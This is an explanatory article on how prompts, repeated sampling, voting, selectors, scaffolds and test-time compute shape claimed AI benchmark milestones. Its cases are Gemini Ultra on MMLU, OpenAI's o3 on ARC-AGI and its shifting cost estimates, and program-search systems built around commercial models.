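# Scaffolding, tools and test-time compute in claimed AGI benchmark milestones

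## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems, and companies and researchers also cite them as evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. They usually attribute the score to a named model, a trained neural network whose internal numbers (its weights) no longer change. But nobody can test the weights alone, because someone has to write the prompt, decide how many answers to collect, choose which one counts and pay for the computing. Those choices can change a score by more than the gap between rival models, and they matter to many milestone claims, up to the disputed AGI claim of September 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

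### Gemini Ultra and the human experts

An early case shows most of the difficulties. On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a new family of language models. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, wrote that the largest of them, Gemini Ultra, was the first model to outperform human experts on a test called MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. (Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive and Demis Hassabis ran its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.)

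MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam and describes how to run it. The prompt names the subject, gives up to five sample questions with their answers, and then asks the real question. Researchers call a run with five samples "5-shot". The tester counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its answer. The model writes out no reasoning and gets one try.

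Google's 90% came from a different procedure, which the Gemini team described in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), under the name "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought". A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The procedure runs like this for each question:

1. The model produces 32 answers, each with its own chain of thought. Because the sampling is partly random, the answers can differ.
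2. A script counts the final letters and finds the most common one.
3. If the share of the 32 that agree is above a preset threshold, the script submits that letter.
4. If agreement falls below the threshold, the script discards all 32 and submits the model's "greedy" answer, the single most probable choice with no written reasoning.

The team picked the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU questions set aside for such tuning. It ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, through the same steps, and published these figures:

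| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-shot, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (previously reported) |
| Greedy answer, in Google's comparison of methods | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought, no routing | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought, with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points under the ordinary method, and Ultra led by about the same margin under the new one. Ultra gained one point from writing out its reasoning 32 times and five more from routing, the rule for when to ignore the result. Routing could combine an 84% method and an 85% method to reach 90% because the two fail on different questions. If the unrouted figure is a plain vote over the same 32 answers, the vote must have beaten the greedy answer on high-agreement questions by a margin worth six points on the whole test, and the greedy answer must have beaten the vote on low-agreement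 questions by a margin worth five. For GPT-4, routing added nothing to the gain from the 32 samples.

Google disclosed all of this, but its publicity was less careful than its technical report. A Google product page compared Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 5-shot 86.4%, with a note that the prompting techniques differed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called that comparison flawed. It also included a reply from Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's technical leads, that the technical report compared both models under the same 32-sample method and Ultra still came first. Dean described that result correctly, but Google's team had devised the method, and it raised Ultra's score by about twice as much as GPT-4's.

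Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded the same month with *Steering at the Frontier*, which describes how its researchers raised GPT-4's score in a couple of days without further training. They started from Medprompt, a prompting method they had built for medical questions, which combines the results of several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with 20. The researchers then added simpler prompts, weighted the two kinds of answer by the model's confidence, and reached 90.10%, just above Ultra and 3.7 points above GPT-4's 5-shot score.

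Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* dismissed both companies' charts. Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra, so it could not know what Ultra would score with Microsoft's method, and outsiders could not check Google's figure either. This seems a fair complaint about the ranking. But the figures are still good evidence that the method affects the score, since each company tested one model with different methods and its score changed by several points.

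The human baseline was even weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% "expert" score that Ultra passed, and no person or group ever achieved it. They used the 95th percentile of human test-takers for exams where they had that data (about 87% for the US medical licensing exam) and made what they called an educated guess for the rest. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Ultra scored 90.04%, which is 0.24 points above the expert estimate, or about 34 of the 14,079 questions in the test set. The sampling error on a test of that size is about a quarter of a point.

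By July 2026, leading models routinely scored above 90% on MMLU, and the test no longer separated them, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Developers have largely moved on from it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the published results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Such a benchmark is called saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as having top models that are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. It uses "stagnation" for cases where the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling. A stagnated test can start to separate systems again when developers add reasoning or tools.

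### The parts of an evaluated system

The 90.04% score on MMLU measures Gemini Ultra together with a prompt, 32 samples, a threshold and a fallback. Everything that produces a score can be called the "evaluated system", and it can include parts that the MMLU result didn't use.

A benchmark score depends first on the model, which is less fixed than its name suggests. Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 96.0% after Google's team gave it a hundred extra training steps on web extracts related to the test. The team published the lower score. A benchmark score also depends on the prompt, which consists of the instructions, the worked examples and any request to reason before answering.

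A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that prompts it, stores its notes, calls tools and chooses among its answers. The scaffold for MMLU needed to be little more than a script that counts answer letters. AlphaCode 2, a programming system that Google announced on the same day, had a much heavier one. Engineers further trained Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model, in separate versions to write candidate programs and to score them. For each problem, the system searched through a huge number of candidates, filtered and clustered them, and ranked those that remained. It solved 43% of 77 problems from the competition site Codeforces, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. *Gemini* estimates that AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of human entrants.

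Tools are programs the model can call, such as a code interpreter or a web search. Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt. Either can change what a test measures. For example, a knowledge exam taken with web search partly tests the ability to look things up, and the answers may be online. People can also be part of the system. Pichai and Hassabis noted that AlphaCode 2 did even better when programmers told it certain properties the code should have, and a score achieved that way partly reflects the programmers' contribution.

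A score also depends on how many answers the model samples per question and how the final one is selected. This is easy to overlook, as Gemini Ultra's results on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, show. Google's announcement gave Ultra's score as 59.4%, based on a single answer per question, while the technical report's introduction gave it as 62.4%, based on a vote among 32 answers. The report's text compared the higher score with the previous best, GPT-4V's 56.8%, and put Ultra more than five points ahead overall and ahead in five of six disciplines. But GPT-4V's score was based on a single answer per question. When both models were scored that way, Ultra led by 2.6 points and in four disciplines, with GPT-4V now ahead in business.

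Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Long chains of thought and repeated sampling both use more of it, which costs more money. The inference budget is the limit on this compute, set in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), dollars or hours. Scores do not rise in proportion to spending. When Microsoft went from five calls to 20 on MMLU, its score rose by less than half a point.

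### Voting, best-of-n and pass@k

There are several ways to turn many sampled answers into one score, and they measure different things.

Majority voting submits the most common answer. It needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, but no judge. It therefore suits multiple choice and numerical problems and works badly for essays or programs.

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and submits the one that a selector ranks highest. The selector may be a second model, a set of software tests or a proof checker.

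pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Here the grader, who holds the answer key, effectively does the selecting. For one question, let p be the probability that a single sampled answer is right. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This can only rise with k, as long as p is above zero. Voting has no such guarantee. Suppose that a model, asked one hard question over and over, gives the right answer 30% of the time, one tempting wrong answer 50% of the time, and a scatter of other wrong answers in the remaining 20%. The table shows what happens with more samples, counting a tied vote as a failure:

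| Samples | At least one answer is right (pass@k) | The right answer wins the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | about 22% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | about 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 1% |

With 100 samples, the right answer almost certainly appears, but it almost certainly loses the vote, because it turns up about 30 times and a wrong answer turns up about 50 times. If the right answer were the most common one, even at 30% with every rival below 20%, more votes would push accuracy towards 100%. Voting makes the model's most likely answer win more consistently, whether or not that answer is correct. Google's routing rule partly addressed this by ignoring the vote when the samples disagreed too much.

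A best-of-n score depends on how well the selector picks a right answer from the samples. If five samples contain a right answer 83% of the time, and the selector finds it in four out of five of those cases, the system scores about 67%. With a perfect selector it would score 83%, and with a random one 30%, the same as a single sample. This is why sampling helps so much in programming and formal proof, where a computer can check candidates, and why pass@k can overstate how useful a system is to people who have no answer key.

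The formula applies only to a single question and only when the attempts are independent. Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into it overstates the result. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one question on a two-question test and no chance of answering the other. Its average is 30%, for which the formula predicts a pass@10 of 97%, but the true figure is 50% because no number of attempts helps with the second question. Greedy decoding normally gives the same answer each time, so repeating it gains nothing. In a refinement loop, the system checks a proposed solution against feedback and revises it, so each attempt depends on the last and the formula does not apply.

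### The ARC-AGI tests

Several of the best-known milestone claims are based on ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks whose first version dates from 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024, runs the series. Donations fund the foundation, and some come from AI laboratories.

Versions 1 and 2 consist of grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and produces the "after" grid for a new case. Version 3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The tasks in all three versions are meant to be fairly easy for people and impossible to prepare for by memorising.

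That makes secrecy important, so the foundation divides its evaluation tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, to verify selected open-source submissions and, in version 2, to run the live leaderboard of its prize competition. Model providers agree to keep no data from these tasks, though some leakage over time is possible, according to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*. The private set determines the competition's final ranking, and very few people have access to it. In version 2, each set has 120 tasks. Scores on different sets are not always interchangeable, because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in version 1 and harder in version 3. Secrecy also doesn't keep a test useful forever. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, although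 their sample included only four private ones. When version 2 launched in March 2025, public reasoning systems scored in single digits (ARC Prize, 2025). By February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page listed a verified score of 84.6%.

Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI use pass@2. A solver may submit two answers per task, partly because some puzzles are ambiguous, and only one has to be correct. The rule limits submissions, not sampling, so a system could generate a thousand grids internally and still submit two. People also get two attempts, and their scores need to be interpreted just as carefully. When ARC Prize launched version 2, it reported a human score of 100%, which meant that at least two people in its study had solved each task. That figure is in effect a pass@k score for a group of people, and the average participant scored 60%.

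For its own tests of commercial models the foundation tries to keep the rest of the evaluated system small. On versions 1 and 2 a model receives the puzzle and returns a grid, with no scaffold for planning or revising. Tools, including code execution, are off unless a published configuration file declares them, and web search stays off because queries could leak the tasks. ARC Prize caps spending at $10,000 a run and reports a single run instead of an average. (On 120 tasks, a score near 50% carries a sampling error of about four and a half points, so small gaps between systems mean little.)

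Version 3 made that minimalism harder to maintain, because a game lasts many steps and information has to be carried from one step to the next. The foundation therefore tests models under two conditions. Its Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes of its choice. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own features for managing long sessions. These can include retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning available at later steps, and compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a session so that the model can continue within its context limit, the amount of text it can take in at once. The foundation publishes the results separately because, in its view, they measure different things.

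## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024

A year after the Gemini announcement, OpenAI reported a result that relied far more on repeated sampling. On 20 December 2024, the last of twelve days of product announcements, it presented o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. ARC Prize had tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and presented the scores with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its senior vice-president of research. At the same event, OpenAI reported a record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

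In ARC Prize's accompanying article, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles within the foundation's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, it scored 82.8% at the lower compute level and 91.5% at the higher. OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York University study in which the average crowd worker solved 77% of the public set.

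### From six samples to 1,024

ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings, which OpenAI chose. o3 made six attempts, or samples, at each puzzle in one setting and 1,024 in the other.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Minutes per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not published |
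| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not published |

Dividing tokens by samples shows where the extra compute went. On the semi-private set, one attempt took about 56,000 tokens in either setting. So o3 didn't think any longer per attempt in the larger run. It made about 170 times as many attempts of the same average length, and since the time per puzzle rose only about tenfold, many of them must have run in parallel. (The public set doesn't fit this pattern. Its larger run used about 86 times the tokens of the smaller one, half of what 1,024 equally long attempts would need, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.)

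ARC Prize also doesn't explain how o3 got from 1,024 attempts at a puzzle to an answer. The scores can't be pass@1,024, because ARC-AGI-1 allows only two submissions per puzzle, so there must have been some way to choose what to submit. Majority voting would work, since it's easy to check whether two grids are identical. Chollet suggested a more elaborate method, a search through possible chains of thought with a second model judging them, but said this was speculation.

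How the system chose its answers affects how to interpret the 87.5%. If it voted and submitted the two most common grids, then the right grid was among o3's two most common answers on about seven in eight puzzles, and six samples were sometimes too few to show this. If a good selector chose the grids, o3 may have found some of the right ones only a few times in a thousand attempts. The score would then depend heavily on the selector, whereas a score from voting would reflect the model itself.

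### The cost estimate and its revisions

OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize had to use a substitute price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure for the six-sample run on the public set, $6,677. That works out at about $60 per million tokens, or $20 per semi-private puzzle. ARC Prize published no dollar figure for the larger run at first. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 to estimate a cost of roughly $1.15 million for the public set, though the token count in the table suggests about half that.

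In March 2025, ARC Prize raised its estimate of o3's cost tenfold, from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle at the 1,024-sample setting. After noticing that OpenAI charged ten times as much for o1-pro, an older and weaker system, it used that price until o3 had its own. According to Dataconomy, Mike Knoop reasoned that o1-pro was the closer comparison given how much test-time compute o3 used.

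In December 2025 ARC Prize revised the estimate again, using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which reversed most of the earlier increase. The table applies each price to the published token counts for the semi-private set, so some entries differ slightly from the rounded numbers that circulated at the time.

| Price used | Per million tokens | Six samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, whole run | Each extra percentage point |
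| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First estimate, December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 | $342,000 | $28,800 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 | $3.42 million | $288,000 |
| o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 | $456,000 | $38,400 |

The last column divides the difference in cost between the two runs by the 11.8-point difference in their scores. There were 100 puzzles, so each percentage point is one puzzle. On the current estimate, o3 solved its first 75 or so puzzles for an average of about $35 each, and the next dozen for more than $38,000 each. Each doubling of the number of samples added about 1.6 points. The larger run nearly halved the share of puzzles o3 got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but used 170 times the compute.

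ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of its table in the last revision. The row still lists the six-sample run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which is exactly ten times the original figure. At $80 per million tokens, the run should cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. The error makes the public puzzles, which are easier, appear to cost six times as much to solve as the semi-private ones.

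The revisions also affected whether the 75.7% score qualified. At the o1-pro price, the six-sample run on the semi-private set would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit it had qualified under. At the other two prices, it would have cost less than $3,000. None of these is the true cost, since OpenAI never sold the model that ARC Prize tested.

ARC Prize responded to the o3 result by requiring an efficiency figure alongside all its ARC-AGI scores from ARC-AGI-2 onwards, because a score could now depend so heavily on the budget behind it. It started with cost, which is the easiest measure to compare between people and machines, but left open which measure would work best. The foundation's charts plot score against cost per task and, according to the notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, leave out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run.

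This was a clear improvement on publishing only a percentage. But the o3 case also shows a weakness of measuring compute in dollars, since the estimated cost rose tenfold and then fell by almost as much while the number of samples and tokens stayed the same. Publishing the samples and tokens along with the cost, as ARC Prize did here, lets readers recalculate the cost when prices change.

### Training on ARC puzzles, and the o3 that went on sale

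The training data, as well as the budget, made the scores hard to interpret. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 of the 400 puzzles. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

Training on these puzzles was within the rules. ARC Prize publishes the training set so that systems can learn the basic concepts behind the test, and it uses different puzzles for evaluation. Some later accounts say that o3 had trained on 75% of the "test set" or of the whole dataset, which would be much more serious, but ARC Prize originally wrote that it was the training set. The training does complicate comparisons, because OpenAI hadn't tuned o1 in this way and some unknown part of the gain from o1 to o3 came from practice on the format of the test.

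The o3 that OpenAI released to customers on 16 April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, which ARC Prize has since called "o3-preview". According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 could handle images, was tuned for chat and other products, and didn't offer the level of test-time compute that o3-preview had used. OpenAI also said that it hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, though the model had probably been exposed to some of them online. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

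On the semi-private set, the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the 75.7% that o3-preview scored with six samples.

At high effort, o3 answered only 37 puzzles, getting 82% of them right, and failed or timed out on the rest. ARC Prize kept this score, which is close to the December ones, off the leaderboard because it came from an easier selection of puzzles. The answers that came back soonest were more often correct, and the puzzles o3 never answered tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed.

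The gap between o3-preview and the released o3 could come from the ARC training, the larger model, the extra samples or the product tuning. These all changed at once, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. The April results do show that no setting of the released o3 gave customers the system behind the December scores.

All systems scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2. The cheaper o3-preview setting dropped to roughly 4%, as The Decoder reported, and the released o3 scored about 2% at low effort and 3% at medium. Most of the drop probably reflects the new puzzles being harder, rather than o3-preview having merely learned the old test, because the 2024 ARC Prize winners' score fell just as sharply, from 53.5% to 3%.

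### What Chollet concluded

Chollet had long argued that language models mostly retrieve memorised patterns, and he had designed ARC-AGI to expose this. He thought they store a huge number of small "programs", and that a prompt makes them fetch one and run it. This works for familiar problems but not for new ones, which require combining known pieces into a new program. He concluded that o3 could do this, and called it a "genuine breakthrough". He wrote that brute force didn't explain the result, because no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores.

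He also thought o3 had two limitations. Its programs were chains of thought in ordinary language, so they couldn't be run like computer code to see whether they worked, and another model's judgement of them could be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He thought o3 also depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled, and couldn't teach itself from scratch as DeepMind's AlphaZero had done with board games.

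He wrote that passing ARC-AGI doesn't amount to achieving AGI, and he didn't think o3 was AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. o3 failed about 9% of the public set even with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and he published three of those puzzles to show how simple they looked. He predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. In his view, AGI hadn't arrived as long as people could still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

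Chollet's refusal to call o3 AGI has held up better than his explanation of why it did well. He had no access to o3's workings, and he said that his account of a guided search was a guess. His article also reports two results that make it less clear that a high score shows adaptation to novelty. Simple enumeration of possible programs had reached up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years earlier, and a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could already score 81% on the private set. Neither system had the general ability that Chollet credited to o3. However, both were built specifically for ARC, while o3 was a general model, even if OpenAI had given it some practice on ARC tasks.

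### Ord's criticism of the cost

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that people were misreading the charts. OpenAI and ARC Prize had both plotted scores against cost on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. A steady upward line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size costs several times more than the last, even though the line looks like healthy progress.

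Ord pointed out that costs behave this way when a system just retries a problem repeatedly. Other researchers had run ordinary language models up to thousands of times per problem and counted the best answer, and their results followed a similar line. Ord didn't claim that o3 was brute force. He guessed that o1, at least, did better than brute force, but he thought the published data couldn't show by how much.

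He objected more sharply to the comparison between o1 and o3. The cheaper o3 setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's cheapest setting, and the expensive one used more than a thousand times as much. The chart had no o1 and o3 results at the same cost, so it couldn't show how much better o3 was for the same money. He asked developers to plot old and new models over overlapping budgets, alongside lines for repeated sampling and humans. Readers could then easily see if a new model's score rose more steeply or levelled off higher.

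Ord estimated that the larger setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Ord later calculated that the 1,024 attempts at each puzzle totaled about 43 million words, close to the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

Many people replied that the price would soon come down. ARC Prize had said the same in its announcement, telling readers to plan for systems that could compete with human work on cost "within a fairly short timeline". Ord agreed that costs would fall but expected it to take years. He used estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year and that hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper, which together reduce costs roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years. He concluded that o3 had shown early what the same money would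 buy in 2030.

When ARC Prize raised its estimate of o3-preview's price in March 2025, Ord (2025) noted that the price had risen tenfold, although everyone had expected it to fall. On the revised chart, o3-preview was barely above the trend line for o1, and he suggested that its training on ARC puzzles could explain the small difference. This part of his argument is much weaker now because the o3-pro price later removed most of the increase.

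In the same thread, Ord compared o3-preview with the released o3. At medium effort, the released model scored about 22 points more than o1, around half of the 45-point gain that o3-preview had shown with six samples. It did so far more cheaply and without direct training on the puzzles. This result is probably the best evidence that a good part of the December advance was real.

### How far the cost has fallen

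By the end of July 2026 there was enough evidence to settle the argument about price.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | by February 2026 | 96% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
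| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The GPT-5.2 Pro result got the most attention. ARC Prize, quoted in Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025), described it as an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year. The arithmetic is right, but the starting point was an extremely wasteful run. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall in cost to less parallel sampling, and the o3 figures support this. Going from 1,024 samples back to six would have cut the cost by a factor of 170 without any new technology, while lowering the score by 11.8 points. The remaining factor of 2.3 means that GPT-5.2 Pro cost a bit less than half as much as the six-sample run, and it scored about 15 points more. This is good progress for a year, but much less than "390 times" suggests.

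Later results show a large drop in cost without such a flattering comparison. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a verified score of 89.0% on the semi-private set at two cents per puzzle, for a model released on 31 July 2026. That is slightly above o3-preview's best score at less than a hundred-thousandth of the cost, using any of the three prices for o3-preview. The model also scores 13 points higher than the six-sample run at less than a thousandth of the cost.

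The people who told Ord that the price would fall were right, and he was wrong about the pace. If the price had fallen by a factor of four per year, a $4,560 puzzle would still have cost nearly $500 by the summer of 2026. Ord's best guess was that AI would beat 88% at human-level cost in less than six years, though he insisted that it would take years. Claude Opus 4.6 did it in about 14 months, at less than the $3 he had allowed for a person. His objection to the original chart is still valid, however, because results from cheap 2026 models don't show how o1 and o3-preview would have compared on the same budget in 2024.

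It's less clear what these cheaper scores measure. The public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 have been online since 2019, and developers have had good reason to train on similar ones. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement in large models comes from better reasoning and how much from contamination or tuning for the benchmark. They are also sceptical because, in early 2026, large models did well on ARC-AGI-2 only at a much higher cost than the contest entries, the best of which had reached 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle.

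DeepSeek's model weakens that second argument. It scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at four cents per puzzle, while o3-preview had scored about 4% on the same test. Developers could have prepared for that format too, but high spending doesn't explain DeepSeek's score.

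## Search programs built around commercial models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Outsiders began running large searches on ARC-AGI-1 in June 2024 and, unlike OpenAI with o3, published their methods. They paid per call to use commercial models and couldn't retrain them, so any gain over the model's own score had to come from the scaffold and the extra compute. This makes it easier to see what the search added than with o3.

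### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

GPT-4o on its own solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles and 5% of the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got much more out of it by having it write programs instead of grids. Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes the method, which took about six days to get working:

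1. The prompt shows the puzzle as an image and in several text forms, along with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. It usually runs to about 30,000 tokens.
2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule and writes a Python program that applies it. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
3. A script runs every program on the puzzle's example pairs, usually three, and compares the results with the known "after" grids.
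4. If few programs pass, the script picks the 12 that came closest and shows GPT-4o what each of them actually produced. GPT-4o then writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. The script runs the programs that got every example right on the new case, and submits the three most common results.

This solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, or 48% with two submissions per puzzle instead of three. Greenblatt also published scores for partial versions of the system:

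| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus corrections | 8,160 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. On that trend, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs, about twelve times as many as Greenblatt used, to reach 50% without the correction step.

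Greenblatt first presented the 50% as a big improvement on a record of 34%. Commenters pointed out that the 34% came from the private set, and that the system behind it had scored over 50% on the public set. He agreed and edited the post. His system later scored 43% on the semi-private set, with 2,048 programs per puzzle. That is close to the 42% expected from his own figures, in which allowing two submissions instead of three lowers the score by two points and using a quarter of the programs lowers it by about six more. So the drop is not evidence that GPT-4o had memorised the public puzzles, though samples of 100 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

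ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Greenblatt's semi-private run at $40,000, or $400 per puzzle, which is probably too high. The per-puzzle figure matches a later estimate by Eric Pang, another ARC competitor, who multiplied 8,000 programs by five cents each. At the same price, 2,048 programs would cost about $100 per puzzle.

### A refinement loop on a small puzzle

Greenblatt's correction step is one round of a refinement loop. A made-up puzzle with one-row grids shows where the feedback comes from. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is black.

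| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Example 2 | 2 3 0 | 0 3 2 |
| New case | 4 0 5 | ? |

Suppose the model's first program sorts the cells from lowest to highest. On example 1 it produces 0 0 1, which is right. On example 2 it produces 0 2 3 instead of 0 3 2, so only one cell out of three is right. The scaffold sends the program back to the model with both its output and the correct row. The 2 and the 3 are swapped, so the model writes a new program that reverses the row. This one gets both examples right, so the scaffold runs it on the new case and submits 5 0 4.

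All the feedback comes from the examples' "after" grids, which every solver can see. The scaffold never needs the answer to the new case, but a program that fits the examples can still get that case wrong. A program that moves the black cells to the front and reverses the order of the coloured ones also fits both examples, but it turns 4 0 5 into 0 5 4. This is one reason to generate many programs and take a vote among those that pass. The second submission also helps.

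Most questions don't come with solved examples of the same rule. If someone asks a model what caused a war, the scaffold has no examples to test the answer against. It could ask another model to judge the answer, but Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, argued that the judge would also only be making educated guesses. He thought a verifier good enough for open-ended tasks might itself need to be AGI. ARC Prize (2025) similarly wrote that AI can reliably automate a type of task if the model knows enough about the area and the task gives verifiable feedback.

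### From Python to English, and a library of programs

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, ran the loop over several generations, like a genetic algorithm. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a first batch of Python functions. The scaffold ranked them by how many example grids they got entirely right, then by how many individual cells, and had the model improve the best ones. Some prompts included several functions, so that a function that failed the first two examples could still be used if it was the only one to solve the third. The system wrote up to 500 functions per puzzle. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a verified score of 53.6% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.

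Berman also tested whether the generations helped. He used 200 calls on each of 60 training puzzles, either in one batch or in four generations of 50. The single batch solved 42 puzzles and the four generations solved 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Greenblatt's increase from 37% to 50% is much better evidence that feedback helps, since the extra programs alone would account for only about two of the 13 percentage points.

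For ARC-AGI-2, Berman switched from Python to English because many of the new rules were too complex to express neatly in code. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes the new version, in which Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, wrote 30 sets of plain instructions for each puzzle. To test each set, the scaffold had Grok 4 follow it on the example pairs as if the answers were unknown, then compared the results with the real answers. If no set was perfect, Grok 4 revised the best five one by one. If that failed too, it combined the best five into five new attempts.

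The feedback in this version still comes from known grids, but it is less reliable than running code, because the model can misapply good instructions. This may explain why, as Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* notes, the approach wasn't possible with models weaker than Grok 4. Berman reported 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle and called this 25 times more efficient than o3, based on the old price of $200 for o3-preview's six-sample setting. At the current estimate of $27, it is about three times more efficient.

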